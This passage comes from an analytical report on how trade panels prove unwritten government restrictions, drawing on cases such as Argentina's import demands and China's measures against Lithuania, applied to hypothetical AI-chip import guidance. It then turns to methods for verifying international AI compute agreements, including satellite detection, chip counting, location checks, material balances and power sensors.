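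This is the broadest of the tests, but the panel still decided against the United States in 1998, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Kodak-Fuji Film Case at the WTO* notes. A complainant had to show that the measure had caused the loss of market access. If it alleged that an old policy survived through continuing guidance, it also had to show clearly that the guidance existed.

### Instructions, direction and control

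Outside trade law, the usual starting point is the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs is the conduct of the state, which covers the official's call to the data-centre operator. Under Article 8, the conduct of private persons counts as the state's if they are in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control.

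Any one of these three links is enough, but it must relate to the particular conduct at issue. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in Nicaragua v. United States (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels, but the court did not treat their violations of humanitarian law as American acts, because it had not been shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred.

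The comparison between companies and rebel groups is loose, but it suggests that Article 8 is harder to satisfy than the 1988 criteria, under which incentives can be enough if the restriction also depends on the government. A firm that complies because it fears for its next permit is responding to an incentive. Whether it is also acting on an "instruction" is debatable, since it could lawfully have refused. Even when a state-owned telecoms company stops buying foreign chips, its decision is not automatically an act of the state.

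These articles are default rules, and states can agree on different ones in a treaty. A compute agreement could adopt the two criteria from 1988, or make each government responsible for every chip on its territory.

### The American position in 2023

The United States later proposed a test that looks narrower. In 2021 Lithuania allowed Taiwan to open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese", and the European Union accused China of retaliating with unpublished restrictions on Lithuanian trade. In its third-party submission in the case, USTR's *China – Measures Concerning Trade in Goods* (2023), the United States argued that what ultimately matters is whether there was "a decision with legal effect within the domestic system".

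To make China's conduct easier to challenge, the United States rejected the high standard of evidence that China wanted for unwritten measures and said the panel could rely on circumstantial evidence. But a lenient standard of evidence doesn't help if what must be proved is defined too narrowly. A customs officer's refusal to clear goods has legal effect even if the policy behind it is unwritten, whereas an official's request that an importer stop ordering may not change the importer's legal position.

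USTR did not define "legal effect", so the term could be read broadly to cover a request if officials then treated applications differently depending on who had complied. On the narrow reading, MITI's requests would probably not have counted in 1988, leaving only the reporting duty and the slow licences. A government could then avoid responsibility by having its officials only make requests. In the film case the United States had argued against limiting measures to binding obligations or their equivalent. The panel in the Lithuanian dispute never ruled on the proposed test, because the European Union suspended the case in January 2024.

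The table applies the four tests to invented cases. The answers are estimates.

| Situation | 1988 criteria | Film case | Article 8 | US position, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs officers refuse to clear a chip on unpublished orders | Yes, without needing the criteria | Yes | Not needed, since officials acted themselves | Yes |
| A ministry asks firms it licenses not to buy a chip, then checks their orders | Yes, if the fall in purchases depends on the ministry | Yes | Arguable | Probably not |
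| A minister's speech urges firms to prefer domestic chips, and they do | Probably not | Possibly | No | No |

### When a regulator only asks why

In 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly asked companies why they needed Nvidia's H20 instead of a domestic chip. Suppose a Northland regulator asks an operator the same question, without hinting at the answer it wants, and the operator cancels its order.

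The first criterion depends largely on what else the regulator controls. If the regulator also approves the operator's new services, the operator has reason to avoid a purchase it would have to defend. The operator also learns from the question that the regulator knows who is buying, as MITI knew who was selling. The operator would have much less to fear if a statistics office with no power over it sent the same question to every importer.

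To satisfy the second criterion, Southland would have to show that the order would have gone ahead without the question. Suppose ten operators received the question and cut their orders by 80 per cent, while ten similar operators that did not receive it cut theirs by 10 per cent. The gap would be good evidence that the regulator's question affected orders. If both groups cut their orders by 80 per cent, a high price or a better domestic chip would be a more likely explanation.

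The timing of a request also matters. In 1989 the EEC accepted that Japan could keep collecting export prices after shipment to look for dumping in general. By that standard, a yearly survey of past chip purchases would probably be acceptable. Requiring an operator to answer a question before its import licence can proceed looks much more like a restriction, especially if the regulator keeps asking until the operator reduces its order.

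The H20 notices reportedly went further and discouraged some uses of the chip. They probably meet the first criterion, but it is less certain that they meet the second, because Washington's new terms may also have reduced H20 sales.

### When a firm reacts to a newspaper

Suppose an operator reads that the ministry has told companies to stop buying a foreign chip. No official has contacted the operator, but it cancels its order the same morning.

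If the report is false and the ministry had no part in it, the cancellation is not attributable to Northland. The operator may have had a strong incentive to cancel, because it believed that buying would anger the ministry, but the second criterion is not met because the government did nothing. Southland could argue that firms in Northland are so used to guidance that they obey even rumours of it. The EEC made a similar argument about what Japanese buyers might think was expected of them, and the panel dismissed it as conjecture.

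If the ministry did call other operators, as reported, the case is much stronger. The 1988 panel looked at the whole system, including pressure between companies and the "climate of uncertainty" that the government's measures had fostered. It did not trace a separate call to each exporter that held back. An operator that read about a real instruction in a newspaper could fall within such a system, but Southland would still have to show that the order would otherwise have gone ahead.

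An official might also have planted the story so that the ministry would not need to call anyone. That would still be government action. A ministry that merely noticed a false report and let it stand would be harder to hold responsible, unless it had promised to correct such reports.

The operator behaves the same way in all these versions and may not know which one is true. Its emails could show that it cancelled because of the article, but not whether the ministry prompted the article. To establish that, Southland would need evidence from the ministry, from another operator that took a call, or from the journalist's source.

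## How to prove that an unwritten rule exists

If Southland suspects that Northland's ministry is telling operators not to buy foreign chips, it has to describe the rule and show that it exists in order to challenge it before a trade panel. Southland could prove a published regulation exists by attaching a copy, but for a rule that officials pass on by telephone, it has to assemble evidence from speeches, company statements, delays and trade figures. WTO members disagree about how much of this evidence is enough.

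### What a complainant has to show

The usual test comes from US – Zeroing (EC), a 2006 dispute over an unwritten American method of calculating anti-dumping duties. The WTO's Appellate Body held that a government challenging an unwritten rule must establish the rule's precise content, that it is attributable to the other state, and that it has general and prospective application. A rule is general if it covers an open-ended group of firms, and prospective if it will apply to future cases as well as past ones.

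Suppose Southland alleges that the ministry holds back every application to import more than 5,000 foreign chips. Attribution would be easy to prove, since the ministry handles the applications itself. To establish the rule's precise content, Southland would need evidence of the 5,000 figure and of which chips the ministry counts. To show general and prospective application, it would need evidence that the ministry treats all importers this way and will continue to.

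Southland could also complain about a single application, such as a request for 8,000 chips that the ministry has left unanswered since March. This would be easier to prove because Southland would need only the file on that request. But Northland could comply with a ruling against it by approving those 8,000 chips, then leave the next application unanswered.

Southland could instead allege ongoing conduct. It would have to show that the ministry had repeatedly held back large applications and was likely to continue, but it would not have to show that officials were following a rule. A ruling against the rule itself would have the broadest effect, because it would also cover future applications. For that reason, the Appellate Body treated such challenges as especially serious and asked panels for "particular rigour" before finding that an unwritten rule existed.

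### Argentina's unwritten demands

From 2009, Argentine officials made many companies accept conditions before they could import. A company might have to export as much as it imported, cut its imports, use more local parts, invest in Argentina or keep its profits there. Officials generally made these demands orally, in face-to-face meetings, and tailored them to each company (Conconi and Schepel, 2017, *Argentina–Import Measures*). The local Porsche importer agreed to export wine and olives, and Nike began exporting furniture.

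The European Union, the United States and Japan brought a complaint against Argentina in 2012. Companies had generally put their commitments in letters or signed agreements, but the panel obtained only a few of the letters and none of the agreements. Argentina refused to hand them over, arguing that it had no duty to make the other side's case. The EU admitted to holding several agreements but said that the companies, fearing retaliation, would not let it release them. The complainants instead supplied a certificate from a notary in Geneva, who had seen copies of four agreements and four letters and described their contents.

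The panel therefore had to decide how far it could rely on other evidence, and its report, WTO's *Argentina* (2014), discusses each kind. Much of the most useful evidence came from the Argentine government, whose ministries had announced deals with named companies on their websites. The complainants also used the president's speeches to show what the government was doing. Argentina objected that such speeches are not binding law, but the panel gave weight to consistent public statements by officials with authority over the subject. It also cited the International Court of Justice, which has found officials' statements particularly valuable when they acknowledge facts unfavourable to their own state.

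Company statements included affidavits from unnamed executives and 17 transcripts of listed companies' earnings calls. The panel treated these statements with caution because neither it nor Argentina could question the people who made them, but it noted that Argentina had not challenged the facts they described.

Argentina wanted the panel to disregard all newspaper articles, complaining that two hostile media groups dominated the press. The panel pointed out that the articles also came from 28 other outlets, and that Argentina had submitted newspaper articles itself. The panel used press reports mainly to corroborate other evidence. It thought notes from chambers of commerce and trade consultants might deserve more weight than newspapers, because specialists had written them for clients who needed to know how to get a blocked import released. A customs agent's notice to clients about a foreign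 AI chip could be useful for the same reason.

The surveys were much weaker evidence. The US Chamber of Commerce sent one to more than 3 million members around the world, and 45 companies completed it. Companies with a grievance were presumably more likely to answer. The panel found that the surveys had "limited value" for general conclusions and used them only to illustrate what had happened to particular companies.

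Argentina's best evidence that it had not restricted imports was that they had grown by 77 per cent between 2009 and 2012. The panel replied that the complainants did not have to show a fall in trade, because the rule against import restrictions protects the opportunity to compete rather than a particular volume of imports. Conconi and Schepel could not see a clear effect in the import figures either. They suggest that large companies, which account for most trade, made deals and kept importing, while some small ones may have given up.

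Argentina also argued that "one or more" of five requirements was too vague a description to count as a measure. But the panel considered this flexibility one of the measure's main features. USTR's *Third Party Submission of the United States* (2023) quotes the panel's warning that unwritten measures could become "almost impossible in practice to challenge" if panels required an extremely detailed definition. The panel considered it crucial that both it and Argentina clearly understood how the measure worked.

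The panel ruled against Argentina in 2014, and the Appellate Body upheld the result in January 2015. The EU had also asked for rulings on 23 specific deals, but the panel declined because it thought the EU had not identified them precisely enough in its original request. The Appellate Body disagreed but did not decide whether those deals broke the rules, so the complainants proved the practice without a ruling on any of them.

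Their case was easier because Argentina did not deny the basic facts and mainly disputed whether its demands added up to a single measure. The European Communities had taken a harder line in EC – Biotech, a dispute that ended in 2006. The complainants alleged that Europe had stopped approving genetically modified crops without announcing a moratorium, and Europe denied that any moratorium existed. European law still provided for approvals, and the applications remained pending.

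According to USTR, the panel treated the moratorium's existence like any other disputed fact and asked whether the evidence supported the allegation. It examined European Commission press releases and fact sheets, speeches by Commission members, news reports of their remarks, and statements by national officials. This and other evidence persuaded the panel that the moratorium had existed. The case closely resembles one in which a ministry leaves applications for AI chips unanswered, except that European officials had talked about what they were doing.

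### Did China's policy add anything to five court orders?

In China – Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights, the EU had to prove the existence of a policy that judges were carrying out. The dispute concerned patents that every maker of a particular kind of product, such as a 5G phone, has to use. Patent owners and phone makers often fight over royalties in several countries at once. In 2020, Chinese courts issued anti-suit injunctions in five such cases. These orders barred patent owners from pursuing or enforcing claims in foreign courts, with fines for each day of disobedience.

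The EU alleged that the five orders resulted from a policy, pointing out that they were similar and close together in time. China's Supreme People's Court and regional bodies had promoted some of them as "typical cases" or given them similar labels. The court and the standing committee of the national legislature had also called for more work of this kind, and one court report referred to building an anti-suit injunction system "with Chinese characteristics". The panel found in February 2025 that the policy existed.

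China appealed to arbitrators, as the two sides had agreed, because the Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear cases since 2019. China objected that the alleged "policy" added nothing to the written law and the court decisions, which the EU had identified as evidence and partly challenged separately. It argued that an unwritten measure needed "a functional life of its own". It did not dispute that the alleged policy was attributable to it.

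This is a serious objection. If five judges read the same law in the same way, the law and their five orders have the same effect whether or not a policy exists, though an outsider may notice the pattern and call it a policy.

The arbitrators rejected the objection in their July 2025 award. What a complainant must prove depends on how it describes the measure, and the EU had presented the orders as evidence of the policy, not as the policy itself. The panel had also found more than "a simple repetition of a similar legal approach". Endorsement at the highest level had shown courts and companies that these injunctions were available and how judges would assess requests for them. The policy could therefore affect later patent disputes before any judge had ruled in them.

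The arbitrators' answer is persuasive on the facts, but it rests on a fairly weak distinction. In the Argentine case, the Appellate Body said that a government challenging several instruments as one measure would normally have to show how the whole was distinct from its parts. The arbitrators held that the EU was not bringing that kind of challenge, although the EU itself had described the policy as a composite of numerous parts.

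Conconi and Schepel had already criticised the requirement in 2017, and called the Appellate Body's attempt to apply it to Argentina "pure sophistry". They proposed a simpler test, under which a complainant could challenge a policy by proving that officials had applied it, and could challenge a series of decisions together by proving that a deliberate policy was behind them. The EU's evidence would apparently have met that test without any argument about how much the policy added.

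Proving that the policy existed left open whether it was lawful. The panel found no breach of the provisions on patent rights. The arbitrators reversed this in part and held that the policy was inconsistent with patent owners' exclusive rights and their right to conclude licences, according to the findings reproduced in Comparative Patent Remedies' *WTO Arbitration Panel Finds China's Antisuit Injunction Policy in Violation of TRIPS* (2025).

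China later informed the WTO that the Supreme People's Court had withdrawn the policy in a notice dated 23 September 2025. The European Commission reported that the notice had become accessible online from abroad. But China IPR's *China's ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026) reports that ordinary searches of the court's websites in April 2026 did not find it. The paper also reports no known new injunctions of this kind since the ruling, though court materials still described the earlier ones with approval.

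The end of an unwritten policy can be as hard to verify as its existence. If outsiders see no new injunctions, the courts may have abandoned the policy, but phone makers may also have stopped asking for injunctions, or judges may be waiting for the dispute to fade.

### The collapse of Lithuania's trade with China

The EU's complaint about Lithuania relied much more on trade figures. After Taiwan opened an office in Vilnius in 2021, China's imports from Lithuania fell by more than 99 per cent between November 2021 and January 2022, while its imports from the EU as a whole rose slightly. The Australian foreign ministry's *Third Party Oral Statement of Australia* (DFAT, 2023) lists these among the uncontested facts. *WT/DS610*, the European Commission's page on the case, reports an 80 per cent fall for January to October 2022 compared with the previous year.

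The EU also had evidence that importers were suddenly having difficulty getting Lithuanian goods through Chinese customs, and it received no substantive reply to its enquiries. From February 2022 China formally banned Lithuanian alcohol, beef, dairy products, logs and peat, citing health reasons. China's ambassador to the EU said, "Change the name and everything will return to normal."

China denied that its diplomatic anger had affected trade policy. It told the panel that customs clearance has many steps where delays can occur, and mentioned disruption from the pandemic. It also argued that if traders had reacted on their own, their decisions broke any causal link to the alleged measure. Outside the proceedings, Beijing attributed the fall in trade to companies that had stopped dealing with Lithuania because their patriotic feelings were hurt.

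The pandemic is a poor explanation, because it disrupted trade with Lithuania's neighbours too. A patriotic boycott is more plausible, since the ambassador had said that Chinese buyers did not want Lithuanian goods. His remark about the name could therefore have been either a prediction about customers or an admission about officials. But while a boycott would explain missing orders, it would not explain why customs refused goods that buyers had already ordered.

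The evidence of obstruction at customs therefore looks fairly strong. The EU would have found it harder to prove that a single decision to punish Lithuania lay behind all the restrictions. The United States urged the panel to rule on that decision anyway, because China could otherwise withdraw one restriction and introduce another. USTR's *Responses of the United States to Questions from the Panel* (2023) adds that the customs problems could be evidence of the wider decision even if the panel did not accept them as a separate measure.

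The panel never ruled. The EU suspended the case in January 2024, resumed it almost a year later, one day before the panel's authority would have lapsed, and suspended it again within days. The Commission said that trade had improved and that it wanted to keep monitoring. LRT, Lithuania's public broadcaster, reported a different reason in *EU once again asks to suspend WTO case over China's trade* (2025): the Commission's lawyers were still finding it difficult to prove that China had imposed restrictions.

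The EU later withdrew the complaint. The Commission argued that it had achieved its main objectives and that trade had resumed, according to Via Baltica's *Lithuania*. Lithuania's foreign ministry did not oppose the withdrawal but said China was still restricting five categories of exports and two Lithuanian banks. If those five categories are the products that China formally banned in 2022, the published restrictions outlasted the unwritten ones.

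These explanations are compatible. Once trade was recovering, the EU had less to gain from a difficult case it might lose. The recovery would not necessarily have defeated the complaint legally, since the United States argued that a measure only had to exist when the WTO set up the panel. The withdrawal doesn't show that the restrictions never existed, or that the EU could have proved they did.

| Dispute | Main evidence | What the respondent disputed | Result |
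|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina – Import Measures | Official announcements, company statements, advisers' notes | Whether separate demands formed one measure | Measure proved and breach found |
| EC – Biotech | Commission documents and officials' statements | Whether a moratorium existed | Moratorium proved |
| China – Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights | Five court orders and endorsement by the top court and legislature | Whether the policy added anything to them | Policy proved, with breach found on appeal |
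| China – Goods | Fall in trade, customs problems, diplomats' remarks | Whether any general restriction existed | No ruling; EU withdrew |

In the three disputes that complainants won, officials had described or endorsed the policy in public. The reported Chinese instructions on AI chips are more like the Lithuanian case, because Beijing has not confirmed any of them. An American complaint about those instructions would probably need better evidence of what happened inside companies and customs offices than newspapers have published so far.

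### How strong must the evidence be?

According to USTR, China argued in the Lithuanian case that the EU, as complainant, had to prove repeated and highly consistent instances of official conduct over a period of time. The EU would also have to prove that an organised policy, rule or norm connected those instances.

China had some good reasons for this position. Trade often falls after a diplomatic quarrel, and a government can't easily prove that none of its officials gave an order by telephone. If a complainant has to show a pattern, a panel is less likely to mistake one customs officer's obstruction for national policy.

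But a state could issue a single instruction, do great damage with it and withdraw it before any pattern formed. A vague instruction can also produce inconsistent results even when everyone follows it. For example, the reported instruction to buy H200s only if "necessary" could have led two companies with the same needs to make different decisions.

The United States replied that WTO rules set no special standard for unwritten measures. In its view, circumstantial evidence such as a sudden fall in trade may be enough if the fall follows a quarrel and has no other plausible explanation. It also thought a panel could give little weight to an official denial from a state that was trying to hide its actions. The United States combined this lenient approach to evidence with its narrower "legal effect" test for what must be proved.

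The United States said that the question of consistency depends on how the complainant describes the measure. One approval damages Southland's case if Southland alleges that Northland's ministry refuses every foreign chip, but it means little if Southland alleges that the ministry decides unpredictably to keep the total down. The second allegation is easier to defend but harder to test. If Southland makes its allegation so flexible that any outcome would fit, the outcomes cannot support it.

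Australia also rejected the high standard of proof and saw no need for "unwavering consistency". It suggested that the panel consider which of the two explanations was more plausible. Australia still expected the EU to prove its case and accepted that China did not have to offer an alternative theory. But it thought China was better placed than the EU to explain delays in its own customs offices. The panel could ask China for records and take a refusal into account.

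Earlier rulings partly support both sides. The panel in the Argentine case agreed with the United States that the burden of proof is the same for written and unwritten measures, although an unwritten one may require more evidence to prove. In 2025, the arbitrators in the patent case accepted that a "high evidentiary burden" applies, but they did not make China's two demands general requirements because they held that the evidence needed depends on the measure alleged. The journal article *Challenging Unwritten Measures in the World Trade Organization* concludes that the correct legal standard is still unclear.

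The two positions are closer than they sound. China was asking for strong evidence, and the United States was defending the use of circumstantial evidence, which can meet a high standard if the innocent explanations are unlikely enough. A panel has to judge how unlikely they are, and a hypothetical example shows how much can depend on that judgement.

### Approvals, refusals and applications that never arrive

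Southland is trying to work out whether Northland restricts chip imports. It expects Northland's ministry to approve 80 per cent of import applications under an open regime and 40 per cent under a restrictive one. Southland learns that the ministry has approved 11 of 20 applications.

Each approval is twice as likely under the open regime, because 80 per cent is twice 40. Each refusal is three times as likely under the restrictive regime, because 60 per cent is three times 20. If the ministry decides each application independently, Southland can multiply these ratios for nine refusals and 11 approvals:

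3⁹ ÷ 2¹¹ = 19,683 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 9.6

The result is about 9.6 times as likely if Northland restricts imports as it is if Northland is open to them. If Southland initially thought the two regimes equally likely, it should now be about 91 per cent confident that Northland restricts imports. If it initially thought openness four times as likely as restriction, the odds of restriction would now be only 2.4 to 1.

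Now suppose that only five firms apply and the ministry approves them all. Five approvals favour openness by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. If Southland looked only at the ministry's decisions, it would probably drop its complaint.

But Southland had expected more applications. It estimates that 20 firms would apply under an open regime but only five under a restrictive one, because officials would have discouraged the rest. The panel in the Argentine case noted a similar effect, that companies plan fewer imports when they face unpredictable demands.

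Southland can compare the two estimates using the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events occur independently at a known average rate. If the average is 20, the probability of exactly five applications is about 0.000055. If the average is five, it is about 0.175. The count therefore favours restriction by about 3,200 to 1. The approvals are evidence against restriction by 32 to 1, so the combined odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of restriction, although the ministry has refused nobody.

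That conclusion depends almost entirely on the estimate of demand. The next table holds fixed the five approvals and the restrictive regime's average of five applications, and changes only the number of applications Southland would expect under openness.

| Applications expected under openness | Evidence from the count alone | Count and approvals together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Neutral | 32 to 1 for openness |
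| 10 | 4.6 to 1 for restriction | 6.9 to 1 for openness |
| 15 | 91 to 1 for restriction | 2.8 to 1 for restriction |
| 20 | 3,200 to 1 for restriction | 100 to 1 for restriction |

The conclusion changes at between 13 and 14 expected applications. Northland would therefore argue that its firms never wanted many foreign chips, and Southland would argue that they wanted a lot.

The figure of 3,200 to 1 is also too high, because it leaves out the uncertainty in Southland's estimate of demand. Suppose there is one chance in ten that demand has collapsed for an ordinary reason, such as a better domestic chip, so that even an open regime would attract only five applications on average. The count then favours restriction by only about 10 to 1, and the count and the five approvals together now favour openness by about 3 to 1.

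Southland could object that the approvals deserve less weight. If officials tell firms in advance which applications will succeed, a restrictive ministry would also approve all five. The approvals would then count slightly against openness, by about 3 to 1, because an open ministry would probably refuse an application now and then. The combined odds would again favour restriction, by about 30 to 1.

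A good comparison might settle whether an unwritten rule exists, but more precise figures won't. The EU had one in the Lithuanian case because it could compare China's imports from Lithuania with those from the rest of the EU. Argentina's 77 per cent growth in imports was a poor guide because it was measured from 2009, when the global recession had pushed imports down.

For AI chips, Southland could look at what the same operators buy for their data centres abroad, where Northland's ministry may have less influence. If they buy a foreign chip in large numbers there but hardly any at home, weak demand becomes a less convincing explanation. Differences in taxes, electricity prices and foreign export rules could still explain part of the gap.

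## Counting chips and inspecting data centres without knowing the rules

Southland has been trying to infer from purchases and licence files whether Northland has a secret rule. To check a promise such as Northland's chip cap, it could count the chips instead.

Inspectors can count chips and visit data centres without knowing a state's rules, and this is the best answer to the problem of unpublished guidance. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements also focus on hardware. How far this approach works depends on how well outsiders can find chips and see what they are doing, and on how many of the promises states want to make are about chips.

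### What researchers expect to be possible

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examined five types of agreement. It concluded that states could already verify a promise to pool resources for a shared project. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then.

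Harack and colleagues deliberately chose difficult assumptions. They assumed that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms might quickly make a given amount of compute more capable. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work without exposing it. Conclusions that hold under these assumptions should also hold in easier conditions. But the five-year estimate depends on governments paying for the equipment and allowing it into their data centres. Without that political will, Harack and colleagues expect AI computation to remain largely unverifiable.

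*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. A verifier has to check that declared chips were used as their owners say, and that nobody is using undeclared compute, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. The last three, which rely on people, could start soon. Baker and colleagues think a state could probably get round the first three until engineers have developed them much further.

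In November 2026, Shih and colleagues divided verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they see as complementary. Inspections and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, re-running a computation under proof, and taps and sensors under infrastructure. They also note that some mechanisms are more mature than others.

| Technique | What it can establish | Readiness in December 2026 |
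|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are | Usable now, mainly above 10 megawatts |
| Supply-chain records | How many chips a country should have | Usable now, with large gaps |
| On-site inspection | How many chips are in a known building | Usable almost at once, if the host agrees |
| Location checks | Roughly where a working chip is | In use on some Nvidia chips, but open to spoofing |
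| Power sensors and network taps | Whether chips at a known site are doing undeclared work | Designs, laboratory tests and pilots |
| Re-running samples in a trusted data centre | Whether declared work matches actual work | Pilots; full scale probably needs years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Potentially any of these, and what officials told firms | Usable now, with uncertain results |

### Finding data centres

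Large data centres stand out in satellite images mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need. A site that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but usually has cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are uncommon on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container.

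The limit rests on a single image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. Intelligence agencies may do better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates visual and infrared satellite methods as feasible within a year, but says images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI. Electricity records could help because data centres draw a steady load day and night, but so do smelters and cryptocurrency mines. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation to see the records.

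Satellite detection is too coarse for a strict treaty. A satellite might well miss a site with 1,000 H100s, which have the same peak speed as H200s. Within a month, such a site could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

A state could also hide a large site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (a September 2026 paper) concluded that a state could technically train on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, though only in demanding conditions. Other states would be most likely to notice such a site during construction, by watching the few workshops that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. An underground site would be easier to maintain, and its builders could pass the digging off as mining.

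### Counting and locating chips

Supply-chain records offer a way to count chips without first finding the buildings that house them, because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Tracing chips to their owners is much easier than locating them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but the facilities it identified held only 15 per cent of the total, partly because it looked only for large ones.

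The records also become less reliable after the first sale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The seller's records would normally list a smuggled chip under the wrong country.

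Inspectors can correct such errors at the sites they visit. They can count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, a March 2026 outline of Scher and Thiergart's work, argues that states could begin inspections almost immediately with current technology. An inspection tests whether a declaration is correct for one site. It does little to show whether the declaration is complete, because inspectors can't count chips in a building that nobody has told them about.

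Inspectors can check chips' locations remotely between visits. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most 200 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. But the operator could extract the chip's secret key and have another device answer from an approved location. MIRI warns that today's chips are not secure enough to prevent a well-resourced attacker from doing this.

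Nvidia has offered a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, since 2025. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the tool at "neoclouds", cloud companies that rent out its chips, outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that its records feed audits by BIS. Those chips are well under 1 per cent of Epoch AI's total. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. Much of Hong Kong is closer than that to Shenzhen, so a check might not show whether an H200 had crossed into the mainland, and it would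 get no reply from a chip still in its crate.

Congress is considering a wider requirement, the Chip Security Act, which would let companies establish a chip's location through inspections, attestations or timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia's own requirement suggests that it can at least establish a chip's approximate location.

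### When the numbers do not match

A verifier can test whether a declaration is complete by drawing up a material balance, a method from nuclear accounting. Suppose Westland, another invented state, has promised to hold no more than 500,000 advanced chips and declares 400,000. Its treaty partners use production, trade and disposal records to calculate how many it should have.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
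| Stock at the last agreed count | 100,000 |
| Domestic production since then | + 120,000 |
| Imports | + 340,000 |
| Recorded exports | − 25,000 |
| Recorded scrapping and losses | − 15,000 |
| **Expected stock** | **520,000** |
| Declared stock | 400,000 |
| **Gap** | **120,000** |

The records contain errors, and the partners estimate that the expected stock has a standard error of 30,000. The gap is therefore four standard errors. If Westland's declaration were right and the errors were normally distributed, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 30,000 balances.

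The partners can be fairly sure that the declaration or the records are wrong, but they can't yet conclude that Westland has broken its promise. The expected stock is only 20,000 above the cap, less than one standard error, so Westland may have made a false declaration and still be within the cap.

The gap could also have innocent causes:

- Operators scrapped chips that failed and did not report it.
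- Sellers recorded chips as delivered while they were still in transit or in a customs warehouse, as the H200s in Hong Kong reportedly are.
- Traders re-exported chips inside servers, and customs officers recorded them as computers.
- Westland and its suppliers counted different things, for example by treating a module with two processors as one chip or as two.

Suppose Westland produces documents showing that 30,000 chips are in transit, 25,000 were re-exported and 20,000 were scrapped. The expected stock falls to 445,000 and the gap to 45,000, which is 1.5 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 per cent of the time. The documents therefore weaken the case against Westland, although they don't account for every missing chip.

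The partners should still check the documents. Scrapped chips have serial numbers, re-exported chips should appear in another country's records, and chips in transit should arrive before the next balance. If Westland reports 30,000 chips in transit every year and its declared stock never rises, that explanation becomes hard to believe.

A balance can also look right when chips are missing. If smugglers bring 50,000 chips into Westland, neither the import records nor the declaration will include them, so the gap will not change. Random error can also hide omissions. Westland could leave out 60,000 chips and produce a gap of only two standard errors, but 60,000 H200s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about five days. A margin of error that is tolerable for verifying a cap of 500,000 chips can therefore be far too wide for verifying a limit on training runs.

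Real records may be less complete than those in this example. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that even after further tracing, about a million chips worldwide would remain unaccounted for. Nobody could tell from that figure alone whether one country was hiding 120,000 of them.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can attach equipment to check whether the operator is doing only the work it declared. Harack and colleagues favour narrow-purpose devices outside the chip. Adding new features to the chips would take years, and neither state could easily prove that its features had no hidden function. These simpler devices might be ready after several months of focused work, because both states could inspect them or make them together.

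One such device is a sensor that measures electric current. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded the current while the chip was idle, answered requests and trained a small model. He fitted a detector only to the permitted work, so that it would flag anything different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, with a median delay of three seconds. Earlier detectors, which learned from examples of training, were 97 or 98 per cent accurate in ordinary tests, but their detection rate fell to 43 per cent for one disguise that was not in the examples.

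In a test on a single chip, Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre had that rate, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, and inspectors could combine signals from many chips, but the single-chip result can't be scaled up without further work. Kimpson also did not test the detector against an operator who adjusted its methods to fool it.

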